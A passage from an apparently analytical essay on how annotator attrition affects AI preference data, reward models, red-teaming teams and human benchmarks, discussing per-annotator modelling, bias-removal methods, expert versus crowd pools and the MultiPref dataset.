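Training a separate model for each group, like copying labels, assumes that the people who stayed represent the members of their group who left. It also requires enough labels from each group, and attrition is most likely to leave too few from the group that most needs representation.

Developers can also model each annotator individually, but this helps little with people who have left no labels. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that, in earlier research, models with a profile for each annotator did no better on new annotators than models that used only the text. An early leaver's few labels might help, but there is little evidence on how many a model would need. The prolific annotators whom Geva and colleagues held out had written hundreds of examples, so even a tenth of their work was far more than most early leavers supply.

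*BA-DPO* (2026) describes a way to estimate and remove each annotator's bias while training a chatbot. Preference data can show how annotators' biases differ, but not a bias they all share. If everyone who objected to long answers has left, the method can't detect that the remaining annotators' liking for long answers is unusual. The developer must also decide in advance which preferences count as bias and which as quality. Because the method produces a profile of each annotator, *BA-DPO* recommends treating annotator identifiers and bias estimates as personal data.

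### When a small expert pool is better

Attrition may matter little for questions with a right answer, because a few dedicated experts often judge these better than a large and changing crowd. One expert who is right 90% of the time is as accurate as the majority verdict of nine people who are each right 70% of the time, if the nine make independent mistakes. If the expert stayed, the pool could lose eight of the nine and still be as accurate as their majority verdict. If the nine share a misconception, adding more people who hold it doesn't help.

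The quality of the annotators who remain still needs testing, because removing inconsistent ones can change the verdict as well as reduce noise. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that inconsistent answers often reflect no real opinion, in which case removing them improves the data. But some people may be inconsistent because the question really is hard, and removing them would make the remaining pool look more certain than it should.

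On questions of value, expertise doesn't give someone's preferences more authority. In PRISM, small groups made worse choices for the population than larger ones did, and groups drawn from one part of the population could choose badly for the rest.

Red-teaming needs both skill and variety, so a developer could keep a small expert team for the hardest attacks and regularly bring in newcomers with different experience, accepting that most of them won't stay long.

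Human benchmarks for AI need people who match the claim the researcher wants to make. The maintainers of METR's software were much faster than the contractors, but they are the wrong group for measuring AI against a capable newcomer. If one group replaced the other during a study, AI's abilities could appear to change greatly.

Researchers could directly compare experts with other raters using MultiPref, a preference dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) describes. It holds 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each with two judgments from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. A developer could train one reward model on the experts' judgments and another on the crowdworkers', then compare the models separately on factual questions and on questions of taste or values. The same design would work for comparing people who stayed with people who left,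 if an organiser collected judgments from both groups on the same answers before anyone left.

The GPT-4o episode suggests that a small expert pool can also notice problems that a trial with users misses. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the update even though the user trial looked positive. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such concerns even when the numbers look good.
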